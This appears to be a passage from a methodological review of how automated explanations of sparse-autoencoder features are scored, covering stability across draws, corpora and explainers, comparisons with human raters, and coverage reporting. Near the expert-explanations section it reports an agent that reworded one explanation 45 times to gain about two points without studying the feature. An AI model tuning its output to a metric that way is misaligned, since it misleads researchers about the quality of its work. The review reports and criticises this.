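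- Corpus: they repeated the procedure on the Pile (the mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and GitHub code.
- Explainer: Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini explained each feature from the same ten exemplars.
- Paraphrase: Gemini reworded each explanation three times, and they scored all four versions on the same test items.

The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.50 poor and values of at least 0.75 good.

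| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection scores were mostly stable under a new explainer or new wording, but no score was stable under a new draw. Likewise, two top-10 lists based on detection shared about nine features when the explanations were reworded, but fewer than one on average with a new draw. That overlap is 2.1 times chance for Pythia and 1.0 times for Apertus. Simulation lists overlapped at chance in both models (0.8 and 1.0 times). Fuzzing lists overlapped most under a new draw, at 6.2 and 4.5 times chance, or two to three shared features.

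### What a new draw changed

The appendix describes the draws inconsistently. Van der Ben and colleagues write that only the sampled exemplars changed between draws, and the explanation changed with them. But they also attribute the instability to the test excerpts, which could cause it only if they changed too.

The scores fit the second account better. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. If the test items had stayed the same, only randomness in the scorer could explain these differences. That is unlikely, because simulation scores were very stable in the paraphrase experiment, which kept the items the same while the wording changed. Each draw therefore almost certainly changed the exemplars, the explanation and the test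 items together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the differences in score.

A better design would score each of five explanations on each of five sets of test items. For detection alone, this would take five calls to the explainer and 25 to the scorer per feature. The published experiment used about 25 calls per feature for all four scores.

Something else changed as well. These are the average simulation scores in the five draws:

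| Model | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

If the program had drawn excerpts independently for each feature, average simulation scores over 150 or more features would differ by only 0.02 or 0.03. Here they differ by up to 0.65, and the order of the averages is the same in two unrelated models. Purity shows a similar pattern, but detection and fuzzing do not. Simulation and purity both depend on how strongly an excerpt activates the feature, so the cause may be how the program selected or ordered excerpts by strength. For example, a random seed shared by all features could have picked the same ranks in the same order for every feature.

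This shift accounts for the negative ICCs. Van der Ben and colleagues interpret them as rankings that are less consistent than chance, but adding the same amount to every feature's score increases the variation within each feature without changing the ranking. Removing the shift approximately, using the published averages, standard deviations and ICCs, raises simulation's ICC to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, and purity's to about 0.12 and 0.01. All four are still very low, which agrees with the near-chance overlap of the top-10 lists.

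### How much of this is small-sample noise

Detection used ten activating and ten random excerpts per feature. The scorer answered yes or no, so the AUROC equals the balanced accuracy, and changing one answer moves it by 0.05. For an accuracy near 0.7, the binomial formula gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 0.10. A single test could therefore reliably separate two features only if they differed by almost 0.3.

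The detection scores in the draw experiment varied less than this formula suggests, perhaps because the scorer rejected nearly all the random excerpts. Their standard deviation across Pythia features was between 0.05 and 0.06. With an ICC of 0.18, this implies that a feature's score typically moved by about 0.05 between draws, or one answer out of twenty. Lasting differences between features were only about 0.02, or half an answer, which is too small for a 20-item test to rank them.

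Using ten times as many test items would raise detection's ICC from 0.18 to at most 0.68 for Pythia and from 0.07 to at most 0.43 for Apertus. These limits assume that all the variation within features comes from the items, but any variation from the new explanations would remain. Paulo and colleagues' tests, with 200 items, are about this larger size, whereas SAEBench's have only 14.

Coarse scores also make the top-10 lists unstable. When GPT-4o mini replaced Gemini as the explainer for Pythia, detection scores had an ICC of 0.75, but the two top-10 lists shared only one feature. Because the scores come in steps of 0.05, many features tie, and the choice among those near the cut-off is probably arbitrary.

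The high ICCs for paraphrases are somewhat inflated because all four versions of a feature's explanation were tested on the same items. If a feature happened to get easy items, all four versions benefited, and the ICC counts this luck as a lasting difference between features. The explainer experiment has the same problem if both explainers' explanations were tested on the same items, which seems likely.

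Small samples may have affected simulation scores even more. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as predicting every token's activation, but their prompt asks for one number per text. When there is no relation, a correlation over ten texts has a standard error of about 0.33, and one over twenty texts has a standard error of about 0.23. Within each draw, the scores varied between Pythia features by 0.21 to 0.35, so chance could account for most of that variation.

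Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57 in every experiment, so Gemini could barely do the task. The stored fuzzing runs that Chen examined averaged about 0.84, with other models and easier cues. Van der Ben and colleagues advise against using fuzzing on its own, but their results can't show how stable its scores are when the scorer performs well.

The explainer may also have seen some of the test data. According to the appendix, it normally received a feature's ten strongest excerpts, and the detection test used the "top 10 activating sequences" as its positives. If both descriptions are right, the explainer had already seen every positive, although the paper calls the test sequences held out.

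### Does the pipeline matter more than the SAE?

Van der Ben and colleagues' main conclusion is that choices in the scoring pipeline account for more variance than the type of SAE. They compared three types: BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and a standard ReLU SAE. The table gives each source's percentage of the variance, again for Pythia first and Apertus second. (The main text of the paper has different figures in places, such as 59 instead of 50 percent for draws in simulation.)

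| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | SAE type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

This comparison is less damaging to SAE research than it looks. The percentages for the pipeline seem to include changes in individual features' scores. For instance, paraphrasing accounts for 57 percent of the variance in fuzzing scores on Apertus, although the average score only ranged from 0.514 to 0.528. For SAE types, van der Ben and colleagues could compare only overall scores, because a feature in one SAE has no counterpart in another. Noise in individual features' scores mostly cancels out in an average over 250 features, so it is a poor measure of how reliable an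 SAE's average score is.

Comparing averages gives a more mixed result. The three SAE types had average simulation scores between 0.60 and 0.76 on Pythia, and the four corpora produced a similar range, from 0.57 to 0.71. Changing the explainer moved the average by only 0.01, and paraphrasing moved it by at most 0.04. A difference between two SAEs scored with the same corpus and models could therefore be real, provided that no shift like the one between draws affects only one of them.

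In the comparison of SAE types on Apertus, BatchTopK averaged 0.70 on detection and the other two averaged 0.62. That is a gap of about 0.7 of the published standard deviations, although the paper describes all such effects on Apertus as small. But in the explainer experiment, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.62 with the same corpus and explainer, which erases its advantage. The most likely cause is that the two experiments included different features. For instance, only one may have counted features with fewer than ten activating excerpts. This discrepancy supports the warning about comparing SAEs across papers better than the variance percentages do.

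### Similar wording and similar scores

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that similarity between explanations can't be used to check stability, because it stayed high while scores varied widely. They turned each explanation into a vector and measured cosine similarity, which averaged 0.89 between draws on Pythia, compared with 0.94 between paraphrases, 0.85 between explainers and 0.84 between corpora.

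The algebra feature is good evidence for this conclusion, since the wording hardly changed. The averages are weaker evidence, because this measure is high even for explanations with nothing in common. One Apertus feature got explanations about headings, the ends of phrases, the passive voice and assembly code, depending on the corpus, yet their average similarity was 0.81. Many explanations may therefore have been quite different despite an average of 0.84 between corpora.

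Similar scores don't imply similar explanations either. Another Apertus feature had explanations about headings, physical properties, the attribution of statements and assembly code. Its detection score was 0.60 on three corpora and 0.65 on the fourth. Someone who looked only at the scores would think the result had been replicated.

### When the corpus changes the answer

Researchers knew about this problem before language models wrote explanations. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined neurons in the early language model BERT. Within one dataset, the sentences that activated a neuron often seemed to share a simple concept, but the pattern was not consistent across datasets. According to a survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. The 2021 paper distinguishes concepts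 that a direction represents everywhere from those it represents only within one dataset, and recommends testing on several datasets. Held-out data from the same corpus won't reveal the problem, because an explanation based on Wikipedia can work on new Wikipedia articles and still fail on code.

Some changes in explanations between corpora reflect what the feature does. One of van der Ben and colleagues' Pythia features had explanations about bacteria and diseases on three corpora and one about computer viruses on GitHub. Simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88, and averaging them would hide the change in explanation. The feature probably responds to viruses or infection in a broad sense, and the four explanations together describe it better than any one of them.

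Van der Ben and colleagues argue that such specialization can't explain the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, since both are general web text. But the Pile also contains scientific papers, code and other material less common in C4. More importantly, changing the corpus also changes the exemplars and test items, so the comparison includes the noise of a new draw. To isolate the effect of the corpus, one would need several draws from each corpus to check whether scores differ more between corpora than within them.

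### A stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers repeat their evaluation several times before interpreting any differences, changing one factor each time. They suggest changing the draw by default because this takes the least work. A score passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift of its top-k lists is at least 2. They regard passing as a minimum condition that doesn't guarantee the score measures what it should.

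None of their four scores reaches an ICC of 0.5 across draws in either model. The threshold for lift is much easier to pass. With top-10 lists from 250 features, a single shared feature gives a lift of 2.6. Two random lists share at least one feature about 34 percent of the time, so a meaningless ranking would often pass a check with only two draws. Five draws give ten pairs of lists, and their average lift reaches 2 by chance only about one time in twenty. But lists that pass could still share less than one feature on average. If half of each list recurred, the lift would be about 16, which seems a more reasonable standard for anyone who plans to study the top ten.

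The check is most useful for deciding how many draws to average. Detection has an ICC of 0.18 on Pythia, which rises to just over 0.5 when five draws are averaged and to 0.75 with 14. Reaching about the same levels on Apertus would take 14 and 40 draws. But if each draw includes a new explanation, the average describes how well the method tends to explain that feature. To rate a particular explanation, researchers should keep it fixed and change only the test items.

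Van der Ben and colleagues also provide a reporting checklist that covers the corpus, the selection of activating examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. It omits the scorer and the non-activating test items, so tests with identical checklist entries could still differ greatly in difficulty.

### Agreement among three explainers and three scores

Another way to check an explanation is to have several models explain the same feature and see whether they agree. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a visual tool for this and used it on 16,384 SAE features of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature has explanations from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each explanation is scored on detection, fuzzing and the similarity between its vector and those of the excerpts, which makes nine scores per feature.

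To measure agreement, the program splits the explanations into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer's phrases have equal weights that add up to 1. A phrase counts fully if all three explainers contributed to its group, half if two did, and not at all if only one did. The consensus score is the average of the three explainers' weighted totals. If each explainer writes one phrase and two of those phrases have similar meanings, the score is (½ + ½ + 0)/3, or one third.

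Kim and colleagues do not report an overall rate of agreement, and one would be hard to interpret. Llama received 20 exemplars from all levels of activation, while the other two explanations came from Neuronpedia, where the explainers received different inputs. A disagreement could therefore come from the exemplars or from the model. Explainers can also agree because they make the same mistake. For one feature, the tool's consensus was "careful examination of records", but an expert found several excerpts that didn't fit.

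In a case study, three experts used the tool to sort features into five categories, such as well-explained features and noisy ones whose excerpts have no coherent pattern. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' labels with those from a rule that applied fixed thresholds, mainly to the average of the nine scores. They judged both against reference labels for 233 features, which one of the paper's authors had assigned with help from a language model. The rule identified only 10 percent of the noisy features and classified 58 percent as well explained. Its F1, averaged over the five categories, was 0.36, compared with 0.62 for the experts' combined labels.

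The experts had an advantage because at least one of them had examined each of the 233 features. On their own, with a classifier extending their labels to features they hadn't examined, they scored only 0.37 to 0.41. The rule was also lenient. It counted a feature as well explained if its average score was at least 0.35, which is below the chance level of 0.5. A stricter threshold would have let fewer noisy features through, and combining nine scores did not make up for the poor choice. One expert ignored the scores, another said they had little influence, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgment.

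### Retraining the SAE

All these repetitions measure the same features again, but retraining the SAE with a different random seed may produce different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares 96 SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 that differ only in their random seed. A feature counts as recurring in another SAE if the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and that of at least one feature in the other SAE is 0.7 or higher.

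On average, a feature recurred in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. Many features recurred in nearly every SAE, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were close to the average. Features that recurred at least 95 percent of the time had higher detection scores than those that recurred at most 5 percent of the time, and 4.5 times as many of them had perfect scores. They also fired more often, on 0.44 percent of tokens compared with 0.18 percent.

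The explanations differed too. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of explanations for features that rarely recurred and in 11 percent of explanations for features that nearly always recurred. From the explanations alone, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with an accuracy of 0.88. An explanation that mentions a fragment of a word is therefore a reason to suspect the feature won't recur, whatever its score.

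Even when individual features don't recur from one SAE to the next, their directions together span a similar subspace in each, so these features are not simply noise. Two SAEs can represent the same part of the model's activations with different sets of features.

An accurate explanation of such a feature doesn't show that the model represents the concept as a separate unit, because another SAE may divide the same activations differently. To test whether it does, researchers have to retrain the SAE with other seeds and look for a matching feature. They can do this by comparing feature directions, without an explainer or a scorer.

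## Comparison with human judgement

In nearly all the tests so far, a language model decides whether a text fits an explanation. Whether people would agree with the model depends on what they are shown and asked to do. Studies have asked people to rate an explanation, to predict activations from it, to look at examples without an explanation, and to write explanations themselves.

### Showing people more than the strongest examples

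In most earlier studies of image models, people judged only whether an explanation fits the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which measures recall. If a neuron responds only to lizards, "animal" fits all of these images, and no rater will discover that the neuron does not respond to dogs.

In the 2026 conference paper *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues used human raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The raters saw an explanation with 15 images and selected the images that showed the concept it described, without knowing which ones activated the neuron. The score is the correlation between the concept's presence and the neuron's activation over the whole collection of images.

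*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, puts the cost of having three raters label every image at about $600 for one explanation of one neuron. A small random sample would cost less but usually miss rare concepts. If a concept occurs in one of every thousand images, a random sample of 90 has less than a one in ten chance of including it. Raters also mislabeled about 13 percent of images in a trial. At that rate, a single rater labeling 50,000 images, 50 of which show the concept, would correctly select about 44 and wrongly select about 6,500.

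When a concept is rare, SigLIP, the model that matches images with text, can guide the choice of images by estimating how likely each one is to show the concept. Let a be the neuron's activation on an image and c be SigLIP's estimate, each with its average subtracted and divided by its standard deviation. The chance of selecting the image is roughly proportional to |a × c|, the size of its expected contribution to the correlation. Images that activate the neuron and seem to show the concept are the most likely to be selected. Images that seem to show the concept but don't activate the neuron also become more likely to be selected, and these hard negatives would show that "animal" is too broad. If one in every thousand images shows the concept, a hard negative is roughly a thousand times as likely to be selected as an image with the same activation and no sign of the concept.

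Each answer is then weighted by the inverse of the image's chance of selection, so the hard negatives don't distort the estimate. The method is weaker for images where SigLIP fails to detect the concept, because they are unlikely to be among the 90 and raters will rarely be able to correct the omission.

Bayes' rule corrects for mistaken ratings by combining the raters' answers, the 13 percent error rate and a prior probability that the image shows the concept. If two raters both say yes and the prior is 1 percent, the probability that the concept is present rises to only 31 percent, because wrong answers are common and the concept is rare. If SigLIP supplies a prior of 50 percent, the same two answers raise the probability to 98 percent.

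In the final version, Oikarinen and colleagues report that the guided choice achieves the same accuracy with about 13 times fewer images, and that Bayes' rule reduces the number of ratings required per image by a factor of about three. Together, the two methods make the evaluation about 40 times cheaper. The earlier version had claimed a factor of 150.

### Which methods people preferred

The 2025 version compared five methods on 100 random neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, with 90 images per neuron and two raters per image. The table gives the average correlation for ResNet-50 first and ViT-B/16 second.

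| Method | SigLIP alone | People, with a prior of 1% | People, with SigLIP's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.24 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.21 / 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.18 / 0.19 |
| INVERT | 0.19 / 0.13 | 0.13 / 0.08 | 0.16 / 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.16 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| MAIA | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.15 |

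Linear Explanations came first throughout, and CLIP-Dissect was second overall. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it was limited to one. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did best because it is the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, which use language models to write free text, did worse, although MAIA can generate and edit images to test its hypotheses. The researchers suspect that both focus too narrowly on the strongest activations and that the quality of their explanations varies more from neuron to neuron.

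They also conclude that automatic scoring with SigLIP is reliable, because it ranks the methods in much the same order as people do. But the last column depends partly on SigLIP, so it is not an independent check. When SigLIP gives a 99.9 percent probability that an image shows the concept and both raters say it doesn't, Bayes' rule still gives a 96 percent probability that it does. They also used SigLIP to help choose the methods and images, and Linear Explanations learned from SigLIP's labels.

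The middle column is better evidence because SigLIP isn't used to combine the answers. For ViT-B/16, the order of the five methods is the same as with SigLIP alone. For ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect moves from fourth place to second. It trails Linear Explanations by only 0.02, and each average has a standard error of about 0.01.

If SigLIP's scores were biased toward Linear Explanations, that method's correlation should fall more than the others' when people replace SigLIP. It fell by 26 percent on ResNet-50 and 49 percent on ViT-B/16, compared with 33 and 43 percent for INVERT, which uses the dataset's own labels, so there is no clear sign of bias. The automatic scores therefore seem good enough to compare methods over 100 neurons, but this result doesn't show whether they would match human judgement of a single explanation.

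The raters were not experts, which may favor simple explanations over those that need specialist knowledge.

### Finding the odd one out

Even when people do the scoring, a low score can mean either that the component has no clear pattern or that the explanation describes a clear pattern badly. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) separate these two possibilities by leaving out the explanation. They call a feature interpretable if a person can tell activating examples from non-activating ones, even if no one can put the difference into words.

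In an intruder test, a person or a model sees five excerpts of 32 tokens each and tries to identify the intruder, the one that does not activate the feature. The other four all come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, and their active tokens are marked. The intruder activates other features, and random tokens are marked in it. A random guess is correct 20 percent of the time.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 SAE features of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, answering 10 to 20 questions for most of them. They found the intruder 64 percent of the time overall and 78 percent of the time when the excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations. Their accuracy was above 80 percent for a third of the features and below 30 percent for one in seven.

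Strong language models found much the same features easy as people did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human accuracy. Three other large models had ordinary correlations of 0.76 to 0.80 with it, but Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.52 and found the intruder 27 percent of the time.

The two people agreed at 0.87 on 40 features. This is surprisingly high for three to five questions per feature, because chance should have kept their agreement well below 0.87 if they had answered different questions. They probably answered the same ones. If so, the figure also reflects whether the questions happened to be easy or hard for both people.

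*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) uses a similar approach for images. It automates a task in which people choose the image that better matches a unit's strongest examples, and it also reports a high correlation between human and machine results.

### A clear feature and a good sentence

Suppose people easily find the intruders for the "don't stop" feature, but the explanation "words of encouragement" gets a low detection score. The feature has a visible pattern, so the problem must be the explanation or the scorer. If people can't find the intruders either, a better explanation based on similar excerpts may not raise the score.

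A meaningful feature can get a low intruder score. If it has many unrelated meanings, each of the four activating excerpts may show a different one, so the intruder doesn't stand out. An explanation that lists those meanings could still predict the feature's activations well. The pattern may also depend on text outside the 32-token excerpts.

People can score highly without understanding the feature precisely. Someone who thinks the feature fires on every "stop" can still easily find the intruder when four excerpts are about not stopping and one is about something else. The random marks may also help, because scattered marks will reveal the intruder if the feature usually fires on several adjacent words. The marks had much the same effect in the fuzzing items that Chen audited.

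Human accuracy on the intruder test had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores. The marked tokens in the intruder test may explain this difference, because fuzzing also marks tokens and detection does not. A feature can therefore be easy to recognize with its active tokens marked but hard to predict without the marks. Poor explanations may also account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because fuzzing uses explanations too.

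In a variant of the test, all five excerpts activate the feature, but one comes from a different part of the activation range. When four excerpts came from the strongest activations and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70b picked out the weak one 51 percent of the time. Excerpts with weak activations thus often look different from those with strong ones, which is another reason not to show raters only the top examples.

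Replacing the explanation with raw examples seems to require a capable judge. A good explanation can help a weak model by stating the pattern it would otherwise have to find. In a study of medical search, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, asked a small medical language model to predict whether features fire on new texts. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with the truth when it read a written description, and 0.31 when it read raw examples.

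### When experts write the explanations

Researchers can also have people write the explanations, to test whether careful work gets high automated scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne tried this in a 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum. They first checked by hand delphi's explanations of 50 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the feature is mainly about what the model will write next, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

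They then built an agent to correct these failures. It could look at weak as well as strong activations, write sentences to test its ideas, change a feature's activation while the model ran, and revise its explanation. Human experts with similar tools on Neuronpedia also wrote explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automatic explanations and scored all of them. These are the averages for the 27 features that all three had explained:

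| Explanations from | Detection | Fuzzing | Similarity of vectors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The agent and delphi each scored highest on 13 features, and the experts on one. (The post's summary compares the experts' 58 percent on detection with the other two averages over all three scores. Like for like, the averages differ by about 14 to 16 points.)

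Parkhamchuk and Payne favor the view that the experts wrote better explanations and the score failed to reward them, although the experts may instead have written worse ones. They think the experts' attempts to cover weak activations, state exceptions and mention effects on the output interfered with the scoring.

One of their examples strongly supports this. For a feature that fires on "so far", delphi's explanation was just that phrase, and it scored 97.5 percent on detection. The expert's explanation also included "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59 percent. Every excerpt that fits delphi's explanation also fits the expert's, so a scorer that applied both correctly would accept at least as many activating excerpts with the expert's. It could do worse with the expert's explanation only on non-activating excerpts that contain "thus far" or "to date", which are rare in random text.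 Unless the test included many of these, most of the 38-point drop must come from the scorer misapplying the explanation.

In a second example, an expert wrote that a feature anticipates words related to applications, which describes its role in predicting the next token. This explanation scored 55 percent on detection, while delphi's description of the input scored 85.5 percent. Detection tests only how well an explanation predicts when a feature fires, so the expert's explanation may be correct but of little help on this test.

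In a third case, an expert's explanation about grammatical words in nonstandard uses scored 30.5 percent, well below chance, although it had seemed accurate in manual testing. The scorer may have misinterpreted "nonstandard", or the expert may have been wrong.

The experts' similarity scores are nearly level with delphi's, which also fits the second reading. Comparing vectors doesn't require a scorer to follow complicated instructions. It can show that the experts identified the right subject, but it is a poor test of whether the qualifications in their explanations were correct.

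There are also reasons to doubt that the experts' explanations were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne judge them by five criteria that the experts had tried to meet. An explanation that mentions more exceptions can also contain more mistakes. The automatic explanations had an advantage unrelated to their quality, because the same model wrote and scored them. Delisle and Tan used different models for writing and scoring to avoid this.

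The agent's results show how explanations can become tuned to the score. In one run, the agent reworded an explanation 45 times to gain about 2 percentage points, without investigating the feature any further. It rarely changed activations to study a feature's effects, and the scores don't reward doing so. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both delphi and the agent. If the script chose explanations using the same excerpts as the final score, some of that success was luck.

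Other scorers could help distinguish the two readings. People could read each explanation and predict which excerpts activate the feature, as in the crowdsourced study. If the experts' explanations helped them more than delphi's did, Haiku's scores would be misleading. If delphi's still helped more, the experts' explanations were probably worse, at least for predicting activations. Using a stronger model as the scorer would be a cheaper first step.

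Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the SAE's features limit how high the scores can go. Comparing features supports this, but the experts' low scores do not, because an explanation can score below the limit for any reason. When a single token accounted for at least half of a feature's activation, the best of the three explanations averaged 91.6 percent. When no token accounted for even a tenth, the best averaged 76.7 percent. These last features may be less coherent, or Haiku may be worse at applying explanations of them. The intruder test could help show which is true, since it measures whether a pattern is visible without anyone's explanation.

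### Five medical experts and 30 features

In the medical search study, experts predicted activations from the explanations very well. Bouchacourt and Brison trained an SAE on vectors that each represent a whole passage or query, so a feature fires on a text rather than on a token. Five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features, along with 30 passages, half of which activated the feature in question. For each passage, they rated how likely the feature was to fire from 1 to 4.

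The average of the five ratings had an AUROC of 0.92 and a correlation of 0.81 with the truth. It was correct for 27 of the 30 passages and missed three that activated the feature. With so few passages, this result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 73 to 98 percent.

Bouchacourt and Brison automatically scored 2,379 features, then drew the experts' 30 at random from the 60 with the highest scores, the top 2.5 percent. The language model's AUROC averaged 0.74 across all the features. The experts had much easier features, so their 0.92 doesn't show that people are better at the task.

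The ranking of features was also noisy, since the model had scored each feature on at most three activating and three non-activating texts. A random order puts the three activating texts first one time in 20. If all 2,379 descriptions had been worthless and the scores had no ties, about 119 would have had a perfect AUROC, about twice as many as the top 60 could hold. The experts' accuracy is good evidence that most of the selected descriptions had not scored well just by chance, if the experts judged new passages. If they judged passages that had contributed to the features' high scores, the selection also favored easy passages.

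The result supports the claim that many of the best-scoring descriptions also make sense to experts. It isn't evidence about typical features, and it can't show whether the automatic scores match experts' judgements of which descriptions are good, because the sample included no low-scoring descriptions. Drawing the 30 features from the whole range of scores would have allowed a first test of that match, with no more work for the experts.

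## Coverage and abstention in reported results

Bouchacourt and Brison tested their experts only on features from the top 2.5 percent, and Huang and colleagues audited only explanations that had scored at least 0.8. Both teams state these restrictions, so readers know which explanations the results apply to. Averages over SAE features often leave out part of the dictionary too, and the size of that part can be hard to find.

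"Coverage" can mean three different things here:

- The scorable share is the share of components that fire often enough for a test.
- The explained share is the share of components for which the explainer gives an explanation instead of abstaining.
- Activation coverage is the share of one component's activations, including weak ones, that its explanation accounts for.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 features fire often enough for a test, the explainer describes 600 of those 800, and the average explanation accounts for 70 percent of its feature's activations. Researchers could correctly report coverage as 80 percent (testable features out of all features), 75 percent (described features out of testable features), 60 percent (described features out of all features) or 70 percent (the average share of a feature's activations that its explanation accounts for).

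### Where components drop out

A pipeline can lose components at five points:

1. The component never fires in the chosen text, or never fires strongly enough to count.
2. It fires too rarely to supply both exemplars and test items.
3. The explainer sees no pattern in the exemplars.
4. The scorer's output is unusable, for example because it contains too few answers.
5. The explanation scores below a quality threshold, and the researchers discard it.

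These losses are rarely random. A minimum number of examples removes rare features, and a quality threshold removes features that are hard to explain.

Minimum fragment counts go back to early work on SAEs. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same minimum of 20 fragments as Cunningham and colleagues, and takes its random test fragments only from those in which the activation varies. The test therefore excludes fragments where the feature is inactive throughout, so it doesn't penalize an explanation that wrongly fits such text.

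Van der Ben and colleagues give unusually clear counts for the first two kinds of loss. They sampled 300 candidate features for Pythia and 2,000 for Apertus, then looked for activating examples in 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each corpus.

| Features with enough examples | Pile | C4 | Wikipedia | GitHub | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, at least one example | 258 | 236 | 215 | 223 | 190 |
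| Pythia, ten examples | 143 | 134 | 131 | 133 | 121 |
| Apertus, at least one example | 244 | 244 | 234 | 221 | 189 |
| Apertus, ten examples | 130 | 130 | 128 | 128 | 128 |

Moving from the Pile to Wikipedia eliminated 17 percent of the Pythia features. Requiring ten examples cut the Apertus set by 51 percent, from the 264 features that fired in at least one corpus to 130, and cut the Pythia set by 45 percent.

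The largest loss came earlier, when only 13 percent of the 2,000 Apertus candidates were active in any corpus, if van der Ben and colleagues checked them all. The share was low partly because each corpus had only 320,000 tokens and an Apertus feature had to reach an activation of at least 100. More text would probably have made more features scorable.

The comparison between corpora included only features that fired in all four. It therefore excluded any feature that fires only on source code, whose scores would have depended on the corpus more than those of most features.

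Van der Ben and colleagues report these counts in their text and appendix and acknowledge a small selection bias. But their reporting checklist has no field for the counts, so researchers could complete it without revealing that half the features had dropped out.

### Testing only the stronger activations

A pipeline can score every feature and still test only part of each feature's activation range. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) wrote each explanation from 16 examples with activations above the feature's median. They tested it on up to 64 activating examples, also above the median, and an equal number of non-activating ones.

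Suppose an explanation accounts for 90 percent of activations in the upper half and 50 percent in the lower half, and the scorer correctly rejects 90 percent of non-activating text. The balanced accuracy is 0.90 on the upper half but 0.80 on the whole range.

Leaving out the lower half probably raises some features' scores more than others'. Paulo and Belrose grouped features by their overall accuracy on the intruder test. The best group stayed accurate from the strongest activations to the weakest, while accuracy in the other groups fell more sharply. If scores for explanations behave the same way, testing only the upper half makes mediocre features look closer to the best ones than they are.

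The lower half may also contain little of interest. Kurochkin and colleagues print the exemplars for one feature, with activations from 2.9 to 29.4. All of these exemplars come from above the median, and one peaks at 3.5, so the median must be below 3.5. At least half of this feature's activations are therefore below 12 percent of the strongest one shown. Someone who wants to know what the feature does when it fires strongly can reasonably ignore the lower half, as long as the score is reported as covering only the upper half.

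Kurochkin and colleagues also discard a whole batch of up to eight test items if they can't parse the scorer's answer or if it contains too few labels. In the appendix that describes this rule, they don't report how many batches they discarded. Some features probably lose more batches than others, such as those that fire on brackets and quotation marks, which can cause errors when the scorer has to return a list. If one SAE has more of these features than another, the discarded batches could affect the comparison between them.

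Sampling components at random avoids some of these problems. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces a language model designed to have interpretable neurons and tests 100 randomly chosen neurons on 20 held-out examples each. The average accuracy was 0.866 (95 percent interval 0.82 to 0.91), compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. The results table includes the intervals and the chance level of 0.5, so the comparison is easy to judge.

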